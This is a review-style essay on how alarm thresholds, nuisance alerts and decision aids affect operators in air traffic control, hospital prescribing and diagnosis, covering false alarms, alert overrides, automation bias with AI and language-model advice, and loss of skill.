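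When the operator has plenty of time and checking is easy and reliable, a false alarm does little harm, so the advisor should have a lower threshold than it would need on its own. Sorkin and Woods therefore recommended accounting for the operator's workload when setting the advisor's threshold, and expected large gains from doing so.

Even with unlimited time, the operator's and advisor's thresholds depend on each other, because the advisor's threshold affects how far the operator's should shift after an alert or after silence. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, consider a case where the operator and advisor both have a d′ of 1 and a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm. On a scale where zero is midway between the two averages, the operator's best threshold is −0.69 without an advisor. With the advisor's threshold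 at −0.3, it becomes −1.32 after an alert and 0.31 after silence.

If hazards and safe situations are equally common in this case, the advisor's best threshold is −0.69 when it works alone but about −0.3 when it works with the operator. Using the second threshold instead of the first lowers the pair's expected loss from errors by only about 1 percent, because this ideal operator compensates for most of the advisor's poor setting. The large gains that Sorkin and Woods expected depend on operator limits that this calculation leaves out.

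Adding an advisor also improves an operator's detection only modestly. If each has a d′ of 1, they would have a combined d′ of 1.41 if they could pool all their evidence. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that the combined d′ is at most about 1.3 when the advisor passes on only an alert or silence. An advisor with a d′ of 0.5 raises the operator's d′ from 1 to only about 1.08. These figures assume that the two make independent errors. When both rely on the same information, as a doctor and a sepsis score often do, the benefit is smaller.

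Not all experiments favour higher thresholds. In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), student pilots kept a cursor on target while watching a traffic display for aircraft on conflicting paths. They detected conflicts more accurately and controlled the cursor better with a system that had four false alarms for every miss than with one that had equal numbers of each, although they complied less with the first system's alerts. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers are somewhat justified in accepting extra false alarms. But about half of the aircraft in the experiment were real conflicts, so even at the lower threshold, 42 of the 58 alerts from the version with only two levels, alert or silence, were correct. The result is therefore weak evidence about a system whose alerts are correct 1 time in 20.

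### Who pays for a low threshold

Designers commonly set thresholds low to avoid misses, which Wiczorek and Meyer call the fail-safe approach. In *ATC Signaling Systems*, a review for the FAA, Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2020) report that makers of medical equipment and designers of air traffic control systems deliberately choose sensitive default settings. They cite a study of 25 heart operations in which the equipment sounded an average of 359 alarms per operation, about 1.2 a minute.

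The table shows how quickly this caution adds false alarms. Raising the false-alarm rate from 0.2 percent to 2 percent detects about 16 more hazards and adds about 1,800 false alarms, or 115 for each extra hazard. Raising it from 2 to 10 percent detects only about 4 more hazards and adds nearly 8,000 false alarms, or about 1,900 for each extra hazard. If each false alarm takes a minute to check, operators spend 133 hours checking false alarms to detect those last 4 hazards.

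A designer may still have good reason to choose the lower threshold. After an accident, investigators can see that the alarm did not sound, and they may blame its maker. A false alarm rarely leads to an investigation, and the operator spends the minute it takes to check. A designer who expects blame for misses but does none of the checking will in effect give misses too much weight in the threshold formula. Suppose a miss is really 22 times as bad as a false alarm. The best setting is then the bottom row of the table, but a designer who acts as if the ratio were 8,200 will choose the top row. Operators then have about 50 times as many false alarms to check, and may heed fewer alerts as a result.

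A low alert threshold is sometimes justified, because some misses are thousands of times worse than a false alarm. But the person who chooses the threshold often has little reason to find out how much harm false alarms do.

### Alerts that are correct but useless

A better detector reduces false alarms but not nuisance alerts. Ruskin and colleagues give the example of a smoke detector that sounds when someone burns toast. The device has correctly detected smoke, so a more accurate sensor would sound just as reliably, but people call this a false alarm because there is no fire.

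Saltzer (2003), in *Representations*, a teaching note for an MIT computer engineering course, traces the trade-off between false alarms and misses to the use of a proxy for the real event. Smoke is a proxy for fire, so a device that could sense fire directly would not go off when someone burns toast. Many nuisance alerts, however, occur because the system lacks information about the operator, not the hazard. For collision warnings, Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguish random alarms that correspond to no threat from "unnecessary" alarms in situations that the software classifies as hazardous but the driver does not.

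Better sensing can prevent some false alarms from hospital monitors. A loose electrode can make a heart monitor's trace look like a dangerous rhythm while the blood-pressure trace still shows a normal pulse, and software that compares the two can withhold the alarm. *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value* (Bitan, O'Connor and colleagues, 2012) tested an algorithm of this type in a ten-bed intensive care unit. In the bed-alarm study, by contrast, two of the 81 "true" alarms sounded because nurses were moving a patient and had not switched the device off, so the sensor correctly detected an empty bed that the nurses already knew about.

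Air traffic controllers receive many such alerts. For example, two aircraft may be on converging paths when the controller knows that one is about to turn. Ruskin and colleagues cite research that classed 81 to 87 percent of conflict alerts, and 87 to 97 percent of low-altitude warnings, as nuisance or unnecessary. When controllers acted on a situation, they usually did so before the alert. Better radar would not have given the system information about what controllers had already noticed or planned.

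Better sensing also cannot prevent unneeded alerts when a danger passes by itself after an early warning. *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, an MIT thesis by Jones, distinguishes these from alerts caused by sensor error. A perfect measurement of where two cars are now would prevent only the alerts caused by sensor error, since either driver may still brake or turn.

Reducing nuisance alerts requires information about the operator. A research plan from the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center proposed delaying a collision warning when the driver was already watching the car ahead, and muting it when the driver intended to overtake and the passing lane was clear. The system would need to track the driver's attention and infer their intention, and a mistake about either could delay or mute a warning the driver needed.

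*Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea with 24 engineering students. The students watched readings from a simulated industrial plant and tried to predict alarms while controlling the water level in a tank. If a student had looked at a reading at least twice shortly before its alarm, and the reading's behavior made the alarm foreseeable, the system muted the chime and showed only a yellow outline. The students preferred this to ordinary alarms, and their correct predictions coincided with muted alarms more often than with unmuted ones. However, they did not control the tank significantly better, and a person can look at a reading without understanding it.

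## Why operators disregard alerts, and when they are right to

When an operator disregards an alert, the record usually shows only that no action followed. The operator may have stopped trusting the alarm, been too busy to look, or looked and correctly decided that nothing needed doing. Each reason requires a different remedy and would lead operators to disregard different alerts.

### Four explanations and their predictions

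The best-known explanation is learned distrust, or the "cry wolf" effect, the subject of a 1984 book by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. As Wiczorek and Meyer describe it, repeated false alarms lower operators' trust, which makes operators respond more slowly or less often. If this is right, they should respond this way to real alerts as well as false ones.

Another explanation is *probability matching*, in which people answer alarms about as often as the alarms are true. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90 percent of their subjects did this, while the rest took an all-or-none approach.

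Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are real is a poor policy for someone who cannot tell which ones are real. Suppose that 25 of 100 alarms are real, and that answering a false alarm causes 1 unit of loss while ignoring a real one causes 10. Answering every alarm causes a loss of 75 units, and answering none causes a loss of 250. Answering 25 at random catches only about 6 of the real ones and causes a loss of about 206. An operator with enough other evidence to pick out the 25 real alarms would have the same response rate but no loss.

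Workload could also explain unanswered alerts. If so, operators should respond less often when they have more to do, whatever the alarm's past record. The remaining explanation is that operators correctly judge that the alert adds nothing. In that case, most unanswered alerts should be ones that needed no action, and removing them should change little.

All four explanations are compatible with operators responding to a smaller share of alerts when more of them are false. The explanations differ on how operators treat the real alerts. In the laboratory, false alarms can make real alerts less useful. In one driving experiment from *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, early warnings that were 80 percent reliable helped people detect hazards about 400 milliseconds sooner when the only errors were in timing. In a second experiment, the errors included false alarms, and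 even valid warnings gave no meaningful benefit. Hazards were not equally common in the two experiments, so false alarms may not account for the whole difference.

### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers get a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close. One sounded shortly before an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington on 29 January 2025, killing all 67 people aboard. Homendy's testimony on the accident, *The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026), summarises an FAA study of 607 conflict alerts. Controllers did not respond to 44 percent of the alerts in terminal areas, the airspace around airports. When they did act, they acted before the alert 67 percent of the time. The estimate cited by Ruskin and colleagues, that 81 to 87 percent of conflict alerts are nuisance alerts, also comes from this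 study.

The figures in the study itself, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), imply that that estimate counts as nuisances all unanswered alerts and those that came after the controller had acted. In terminal areas, 44 percent of alerts got no response, and controllers had already acted in about 67 percent of the remaining 56 percent, which makes about 81 percent in total. For en-route traffic, where 62 percent got no response, the same calculation gives about 87 percent.

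Most of these alerts were probably useless. In terminal areas, 43 percent of the aircraft involved were in a special category, such as military flights or helicopters whose routes the controller had already arranged. More than a third of terminal alerts lasted 15 seconds or less, too short for any response to have ended them. None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the wider sample led to an operational error, meaning a loss of the required separation between aircraft.

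But this way of counting treats almost any unanswered alert as a nuisance, even if the controller overlooked a real conflict and one of the pilots happened to turn. The sample is also too small to rule out rare failures. With no errors in 1,573 alerts, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 500. The FAA had asked for the research after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly, but the sample included no such incident. Allendoerfer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not know what each controller knew at the time. They warn that nuisance alerts may desensitise controllers, but base this on research in other fields.

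*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for that desensitisation directly, using aircraft tracks to sort 495 en-route alerts into true and false. Forty-five percent were false, ranging from 28 to 58 percent across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded more slowly. A conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), adds that losses of separation were no more common where false alerts were more frequent.

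The 87 percent nuisance rate is higher than the 45 percent false alert rate mostly because it also counts true alerts about conflicts that the controller was already handling. Both teams found that controllers often acted before the alert.

These results count against learned distrust, and against matching by people who cannot tell real alarms from false ones, because both predict that controllers would neglect true alerts. Controllers can check an alert on their radar display, so they need not rely on the alarm's past record. But all of the centres had many false alerts, so comparing them could not reveal a loss of trust common to them all. Conflicts that were difficult to visualise also led controllers to rely more on the system yet comply less with its alerts, even though their own judgement is probably weakest in those cases.

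Allendoerfer and colleagues wanted the FAA to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority, whereas Wickens and colleagues saw no need for substantial changes to the algorithms. The second view fits the evidence on missed conflicts better. But even an alert that needs no response makes a controller look away from something else, and neither study measured how much this affects the controller's other work.

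The controller in the Washington collision did respond to the conflict alert, although the accident is sometimes taken as a case of an ignored alarm. Homendy puts the response about 6 seconds after the alert began, even though the controller was finishing an exchange with another helicopter. In a study cited in the same testimony, tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to detect abnormal events. Conflict alerts had been audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the previous half hour, but their frequency had not led the controller to ignore this one. The NTSB criticised what the controller then told the crews. The tower supervisor did not recall the alert, which might suggest learned distrust, but the NTSB concluded that the supervisor was probably less vigilant after a long time on duty.

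### Overrides of prescribing alerts

Doctors respond to prescription alerts even less often than controllers respond to conflict alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46 to 96 percent. An earlier review had found almost the same range, 49 to 96 percent.

Across studies, expert reviewers considered 29 to 100 percent of overrides appropriate. For alerts about interactions between two drugs, the range was 0 to 95 percent. Reviewers agreed closely with one another in each study that measured agreement, so the spread probably comes from differences in the alerts and in the criteria for an appropriate override. Poly and colleagues also list five studies that examined harm, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events.

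Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied drug-interaction alerts at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard hospitals. Although the hospitals had already pruned their rules to reduce false alarms, doctors and other prescribers accepted only 40 percent of 24,849 alerts over three years. The researchers then examined 496 overrides, eight from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, and judged 68.2 percent appropriate. Of the 158 inappropriate overrides, 45 put the patient at risk of a serious fall in blood pressure and 34 at risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to too much serotonin activity. The share of appropriate overrides may differ among prescribers who override less often.

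A reasonable override can also leave the patient unprotected. The most common reason prescribers gave for overriding was that they would monitor the patient as the alert recommended. Slight and colleagues checked the records for 121 appropriate overrides with that reason and found that the monitoring happened in only 43. Studies that count such overrides as safe without checking for the monitoring will therefore overstate how many were safe.

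Sound judgement seems to explain most of the overrides at the Harvard practices, but not the third that were inappropriate. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested other explanations in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Much of the data came from reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They were also 10 percent less likely to accept one for every 5-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year.

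The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference, which is evidence against the simplest workload explanation, though an annual total only crudely measures how rushed someone is when an alert appears. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders also did not decline over time, so there was no sign that familiarity alone reduced the response. Ancker and colleagues cite a contrary case, in which doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

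The effect of repeats has more than one possible explanation. A second reminder about the same patient often contains nothing new, and a clinician may be right to dismiss it. The clinician could equally be dismissing it because they are overloaded. Ancker and colleagues could not individually judge the more than one million alerts in their data, so they could not separate the two explanations. Some repeats result from an entry in the patient's record. A clinician interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) described patients whose itching from opioids had been recorded as an allergy. Every new opioid order then triggered an allergy alert, and the clinician had to explain again that the allergy was not real.

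Poor timing can make people dismiss a useful alert. One hospital clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and getting a prompt to update the patient's resuscitation status, which was not a priority at that moment. A record of overrides would not show whether a dismissed prompt was badly timed or unnecessary.

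If doctors disregard alerts out of sound judgement, removing useless alerts should not change their prescribing much. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test at a Japanese university hospital, where 55 percent of the doctors surveyed said they sometimes dismissed alerts without examining them. The hospital removed two types of alert that together had interrupted doctors about 13,000 times a month. One told them that a drug was classed as powerful. The other appeared when a prescription contained seven or more drugs, because prescribing that many reduced the hospital's reimbursement.

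Takizawa and colleagues conclude that the removal did not significantly alter prescribing, but the share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point, a statistically significant increase. The share with powerful drugs did not jump, and afterwards it trended downwards. The alert for powerful drugs therefore seems to have been useless, while the one for seven or more drugs may have had a slight effect. The researchers observed no patient harm from the change. Both alerts were administrative or informational, so the result is little guide to what would happen if a hospital removed warnings about dangerous interactions. The analysis also did not cover whether doctors paid more attention to the remaining alerts, as they should have if distrust or overload had been the problem.

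### What an override rate leaves out

A raw override rate depends on both the quality of the alerts and the quality of the doctor's decisions. Judging whether the overrides were appropriate helps less than it might seem. The table shows three imaginary doctors who each receive 1,000 alerts.

| Doctor | Alerts that need action | Alerts overridden | Overrides that are appropriate | Needed alerts overridden |
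|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, who overrides at random | 300 | 600 | 70% | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| B, who checks each alert | 300 | 600 | 95% | 30 of 300 (10%) |
| C, who overrides at random and has more useless alerts | 50 | 900 | 95% | 45 of 50 (90%) |

Doctors A and B have the same override rate, but A overrides six times as many needed alerts. The same share of B's and C's overrides is appropriate, but C almost never responds to alerts that need action. C's overrides look good only because nearly all of the alerts are useless. A prescriber who dismissed every alert unread would likewise reach the Harvard study's 68.2 percent if that share of the alerts needed no action.

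The share of needed alerts that operators override is a much better measure of failure. Reviewers must judge both accepted and overridden alerts to calculate it, but Slight and colleagues judged only the overridden ones. Wickens and colleagues came closer to measuring it in air traffic control, because they classified alerts as true or false whether or not the controller had responded.

That measure still does not show whether the alert made any difference, since the operator might have acted without it. The direct test is to compare decisions with and without the alert, ideally in a randomised trial. Khan and Schnipper describe teams at a Boston hospital that already run new alerts silently for a few weeks before launch. Records from such a period could provide a cheaper test, since they would show how often doctors deal with the problem unprompted.

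Comparisons of this kind are more encouraging than override rates. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, 58 of which reported that alerts improved prescribing. The randomised trials were less consistent, with 8 of 13 finding an improvement. Only three of these trials reported patient outcomes, and most of the 69 studies did not meet the reviewers' quality criteria. There is therefore fairly good evidence that alerts improve prescribing, but much less that they help patients.

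An alert with a low acceptance rate may still be useful, and a threshold may be right even if it produces a high share of false alarms. A member of the information systems staff told Khan and Schnipper that an alert was "really good" if clinicians accepted it even 20 percent of the time. That may be true of a particular alert, but its acceptance rate alone is not enough to establish it.

### Graded and tiered alerts

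A *graded alert* has several levels that show the operator how serious, urgent or likely the hazard is. Current conflict alerts are not graded. The software uses three separate algorithms to detect conflicts, but the controller gets the same sound and flashing letters whichever one triggers the alert. Homendy reports that the NTSB has recommended changing the alerts to reflect the severity of the conflict.

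FAA researchers Allendoerfer and colleagues had suggested something similar 19 years earlier. They proposed three alert levels based on the time left before the aircraft would come too close. At the lowest level, only a small label would flash, slowly and without sound. At the highest, the aircraft's whole data display would flash fast, with a high-pitched tone. They also considered grading alerts by the likelihood of a conflict, which would require a model built from the outcomes of past alerts.

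Grading alerts by likelihood gives operators information that a single alarm leaves out. In the worked example on rare hazards, 95 of the detector's 2,093 alerts were real. If a stricter threshold separates strong alerts from weak ones, 79 of the 279 strong alerts are real, or 28 percent, compared with 16 of the 1,814 weak alerts, or less than 1 percent. An operator who checks just the strong alerts finds 83 percent of the detected hazards by checking about an eighth of the alerts. But operators will probably learn to ignore the weak alerts, and would then miss the other 16 hazards.

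Allendoerfer and colleagues cite several experiments in which graded alerts reduced the harm from false alarms, most clearly under high workload. They still recommend testing prototypes with controllers first, because it is hard to set the boundaries between alert levels.

Hospitals more often use tiers based on severity. At the Harvard practices, a level 1 alert warned of a life-threatening interaction, and the prescriber had to discontinue one of the drugs to proceed. Level 2 alerts interrupted the prescriber, who could override them by giving a reason, and level 3 alerts appeared without interrupting. All the overrides that Slight and colleagues examined were at level 2, so tiering did not prevent frequent or inappropriate overrides at that level. The study did not include an untiered system for comparison, so it cannot show whether tiering increased acceptance.

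Alerts in the lowest tier may still have some effect. Bell and colleagues found four studies of purely passive alerts. All four reported better prescribing, but none was a randomised trial.

The clinicians whom Khan and Schnipper interviewed wanted interruptions and false positives to be in proportion to the danger. But one of the people who approve alerts said that colleagues favoured aggressive alerts because they feared that somebody would otherwise miss something. If every committee that shares this fear puts its own alert in the top tier, clinicians will soon be unable to tell from the tier how serious a danger is.

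Severity levels also don't stop alerts about a serious hazard that the operator already knows about. Allendoerfer and colleagues proposed a kind of snooze button for these alerts. A controller who had dealt with a conflict could silence the alert, but it would return if the aircraft were still in conflict after, say, 20 seconds, or if the time left before they came too close fell below a stricter limit.

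## Why operators accept wrong advice and stop checking

Operators who trust an advisor too much can follow its wrong advice (errors of commission) or miss hazards it did not flag (errors of omission). People also miss hazards and reach wrong conclusions on their own, so measuring the advisor's influence requires comparing operators who use it with people who face the same cases without it.

### An aid that failed on 12 events in 100

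*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) made this comparison with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. The details here come from *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA. Each student used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Over eight short flights, 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, required the student to press a button. Half the students had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

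Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Students without the aid outperformed those with it on these 12 events, but not over all 100 events combined. The paper's abstract reports their better performance without this qualification.

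| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 | +11.2 |
| 12 on which it was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 | −6.2 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 | +5.0 |

On average, each failure of the aid lowered the students' score about four times as much as each correct announcement raised it. At those rates, the aid would do more harm than good if it failed on more than about 1 event in 5. This is a rough estimate, because students would probably trust a less accurate aid less. The score also gives every event equal weight, so an aid that fails mainly on unusual events could improve the total score and still make a serious accident more likely.

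### How an early suggestion affects planning

Following a wrong instruction to press a button is a simple error of commission. When the problem is more open-ended, a recommendation can also change how the operator thinks about it. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots four flights that had run into bad weather. All the pilots could sketch new routes on a map, and the computer worked out the time and fuel. Ten pilots had only this tool. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within chosen limits on turbulence and rain. For the remaining ten, the computer suggested a route as soon as the problem appeared. Its calculations ignored the chance that the weather forecast was wrong.

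On one flight, the computer's suggestions helped. Tailwinds made it quicker to pass north of a storm, and 19 of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions went north. Four of the ten who had only the sketching tool went south, which took about 8 minutes longer and used about 3 percent more fuel. Three of those ten pilots had not looked at the winds.

On another flight, the computer first suggested a route between two severe thunderstorms that might grow and merge. Four of the ten pilots who automatically received this suggestion chose the route, as did three of the ten who could ask for suggestions and one of the ten who only sketched routes. These differences could easily arise by chance in such small groups, and Layton and colleagues report no statistical test.

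The evidence that suggestions changed how the pilots planned is stronger. On a third flight, 18 of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions took the computer's route, which passed close to a storm, compared with two of the ten who only sketched. Most of the others kept farther away. Pilots who sketched had to choose a route one leg at a time, so they zoomed in on the point where the aircraft would turn back towards the storm and considered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Pilots who saw a complete route on the national map mostly decided it looked fine. Both routes were reasonable in this case, but accepting a route because it looks fine on the national map is dangerous when the route is poor.

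Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. On the flight with the two thunderstorms, nine of the ten pilots who received an automatic suggestion explored alternatives in detail, compared with five of the ten who only sketched routes. Several of the nine worked out a better route to the west, rejected it because of moderate turbulence near the end, and went back to the computer's route without questioning the forecast around it. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. Alberdi and colleagues also object to the term "overreliance", because it encourages organisations to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes.

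*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith et al., 1997) reports on the same kind of planning by the 30 pilots and 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. It concludes that an early suggestion affects how people assess the situation as well as how they compare solutions. But planning without suggestions did not guarantee a good route. One pilot with only the sketching tool flew around the storms to the east and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route required.

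### Right and wrong advice in medicine

Language models have raised the same problem in medicine. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors to each answer 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. The doctors first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from the guidelines and textbooks it cited, and could change their own answer. The invitation did not mention that some of the model's answers were wrong.

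The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. They ended up with the right answer in 110 of the 171 cases where they had been wrong and the model was right, and gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they had been right and the model was wrong. They accepted right advice more often than wrong advice, but the gain was large mainly because the model was right so often.

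The published counts imply that the model answered 87.5 percent of the questions correctly. The doctors would have scored higher if they had copied every answer, but they would have missed the 48 cases that they got right and the model got wrong. Copying would also look worse in a clinic than it does in a written test, where the doctor and the model have the same information.

The cited passages seem to have affected which wrong answers the doctors accepted. Doctors gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they judged that at least one passage supported the model's wrong answer, and in 2 of 25 when they saw no support. These numbers are small, and the doctors rated the passages after seeing the model's answer, so some may have rated a passage as supportive because the answer had already persuaded them.

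Training in the use of AI may not be enough to prevent these errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, compared doctors who received some erroneous advice from a language model with those who received only error-free advice. According to the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the graders did not know which group a doctor was in. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which flawed suggestions from a language model reduced doctors' accuracy despite their training in AI. But a comparison with error-free advice cannot show whether doctors would have done better with no advice.

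Experience partly protects operators from accepting wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. An AI system in clinical use might make far fewer errors, so these results are better evidence of how readers respond to wrong suggestions than of how often patients would be harmed.

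Some doctors who agree with wrong advice would have made the same mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens in 260 spoken consultations between thirteen family doctors in Spain and simulated patients. In some consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the rest, it produced suggestions that the doctor could not see.

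With the assistant, doctors included the right diagnosis in their list of up to three in 74.6 percent of consultations, up from 62.3 percent without it. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 percent of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8 percent of the time if they could not. Seeing the suggestion therefore accounts for at most about 17 percentage points of the agreement, and that difference was not statistically significant. At least one author is affiliated with the assistant's maker.

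### When it is rational to stop looking

Advice can also make decisions worse even when it is always right and the operator responds to it rationally. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models an operator who receives advice and then decides how much more information to gather before acting. Gathering information takes time and effort, so the operator stops when gathering more would no longer be worth it.

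Their simplest harmful case is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who has one of three conditions. Treatment is worth 3 units if the condition is severe, 1 if it is low-risk, and −3 if it makes treatment unsuitable. Not treating is always worth 0. The probabilities are 10 percent for severe, 30 percent for low-risk, and 60 percent for unsuitable.

The cost of investigating is the average amount by which it reduces the doctor's uncertainty. The model measures uncertainty by Shannon entropy,

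H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each condition and the logarithm is natural. Without advice, treating everyone would lose an average of 1.2 units per patient, so the doctor carries out a moderately thorough investigation and treats the patients for whom the results look favourable. With advice, an AI tells the doctor whether the condition is severe and is never wrong, but it cannot distinguish the other two conditions.

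The table applies the model to 1,000 patients.

| | Patients | Treated without advice | Treated with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 86 | 100 |
| Low-risk | 300 | 133 | 0 |
| Unsuitable for treatment | 600 | 9 | 0 |
| Total value of treatment | | 364 | 300 |
| Cost of investigation | | 244 | 0 |
| Value minus cost | | 120 | 300 |

Without the AI, the same investigation finds both severe and low-risk patients. The AI identifies all the severe ones, so the doctor would now investigate only to find low-risk patients, who gain less from treatment. After the AI rules out a severe condition, the patient has a one-third chance of being low-risk. A test that settled the question would gain 0.33 units on average but use up 0.64. Less thorough tests would also use up more than they gain, so the doctor stops investigating and treats none of these patients.

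The AI helps the doctor treat 14 more severe patients and avoid 9 harmful treatments, but 133 low-risk patients go without treatment that would have helped them. The total value of treatment falls by 17.6 percent, though the doctor is still better off once the saved effort is counted. Whether this outcome is bad depends on what investigating requires. If it mostly takes the doctor's effort, patients lose so that the doctor can save work. If it uses scarce hospital resources, stopping may be the right choice. Chen and colleagues also give an example, with effort measured differently, in which advice leaves the operator worse off even after counting the saved effort.

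This kind of harm cannot occur in their model when there are only two possible states, such as ill and well, because there is only one question to settle and so no other question that the advice could discourage the operator from investigating. With three or more states, improving the advice can make decisions worse before it makes them better. An advisor that provides some of the information may discourage an operator from looking for the rest long before the advisor can supply it.

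### Complacency as a lapse of attention

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) explains the failure to check mainly by how operators divide their attention. In this account, operators become complacent when several tasks compete for their attention and they give too little to the automated one. Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not remove it. An operator may even look at evidence that contradicts the advice without taking it in.

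If operators stop checking because it is not worth the effort, as in the model of costly information, they should check more when checking becomes easier or mistakes become more serious. If they stop because their attention lapses, reducing their other tasks should help more.

The flight-simulator experiment fits the attention account better. Students needed only a glance at the same screen to check an instruction, yet they followed about two-thirds of the wrong ones. However, even a glance took their eyes off the moving target, and they had little to lose from a mistake.

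Skitka reports another experiment with 144 students, in which 48 worked alone and the rest in pairs. Having a second crew member did not significantly reduce how often students followed wrong instructions or missed unannounced events. However, the second person also had arithmetic problems to solve, which divided the pair's attention. Telling students they must verify every instruction did not significantly help, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Students who learned beforehand about both kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

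Explaining the errors may have worked better for errors of commission than for errors of omission because each instruction prompts the operator to check, whereas nothing does when the aid fails to announce an event. Neither account fully explains why the pilots who examined alternative routes still returned to a poor suggestion.

### Loss of skill

An operator who gets used to an advisor may also perform worse when it is absent. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths in the bowel video, but doctors still performed some examinations without it.

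The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the system arrived with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. If AI caused the whole drop, about 1 in 17 patients examined without it had an adenoma that doctors would previously have found.

The study was observational, so other changes in patients, workload or procedure could explain some or all of the drop. The detection rate in examinations with the AI was about 25 percent, which was also below the earlier unaided rate. This could mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that takes years to acquire. The doctors may instead have started searching less carefully, a habit that might be easier to reverse. A stronger test would randomly assign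 some doctors to use the AI for several months and others to work without it, then compare how well both groups perform unaided.

### Having the operator judge first

An advisor can withhold its advice until the operator has recorded an answer, which prevents the advice from shaping the operator's first look at the problem the way it shaped the pilots'. The dermatology study used this order, and when doctors were right at first and the model was wrong, they still gave up their answer about a third of the time. The study cannot show whether the order reduced such errors, because no group saw the model's answer first. Some of the improvement in accuracy may have come from doctors thinking about the question again.

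Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs that made people think before using an AI's advice, one of which required an initial decision. Taken together, the three led people to accept wrong advice less often than designs that only showed an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced their acceptance of wrong advice, so an organisation that adopts one may struggle to get staff to use it.

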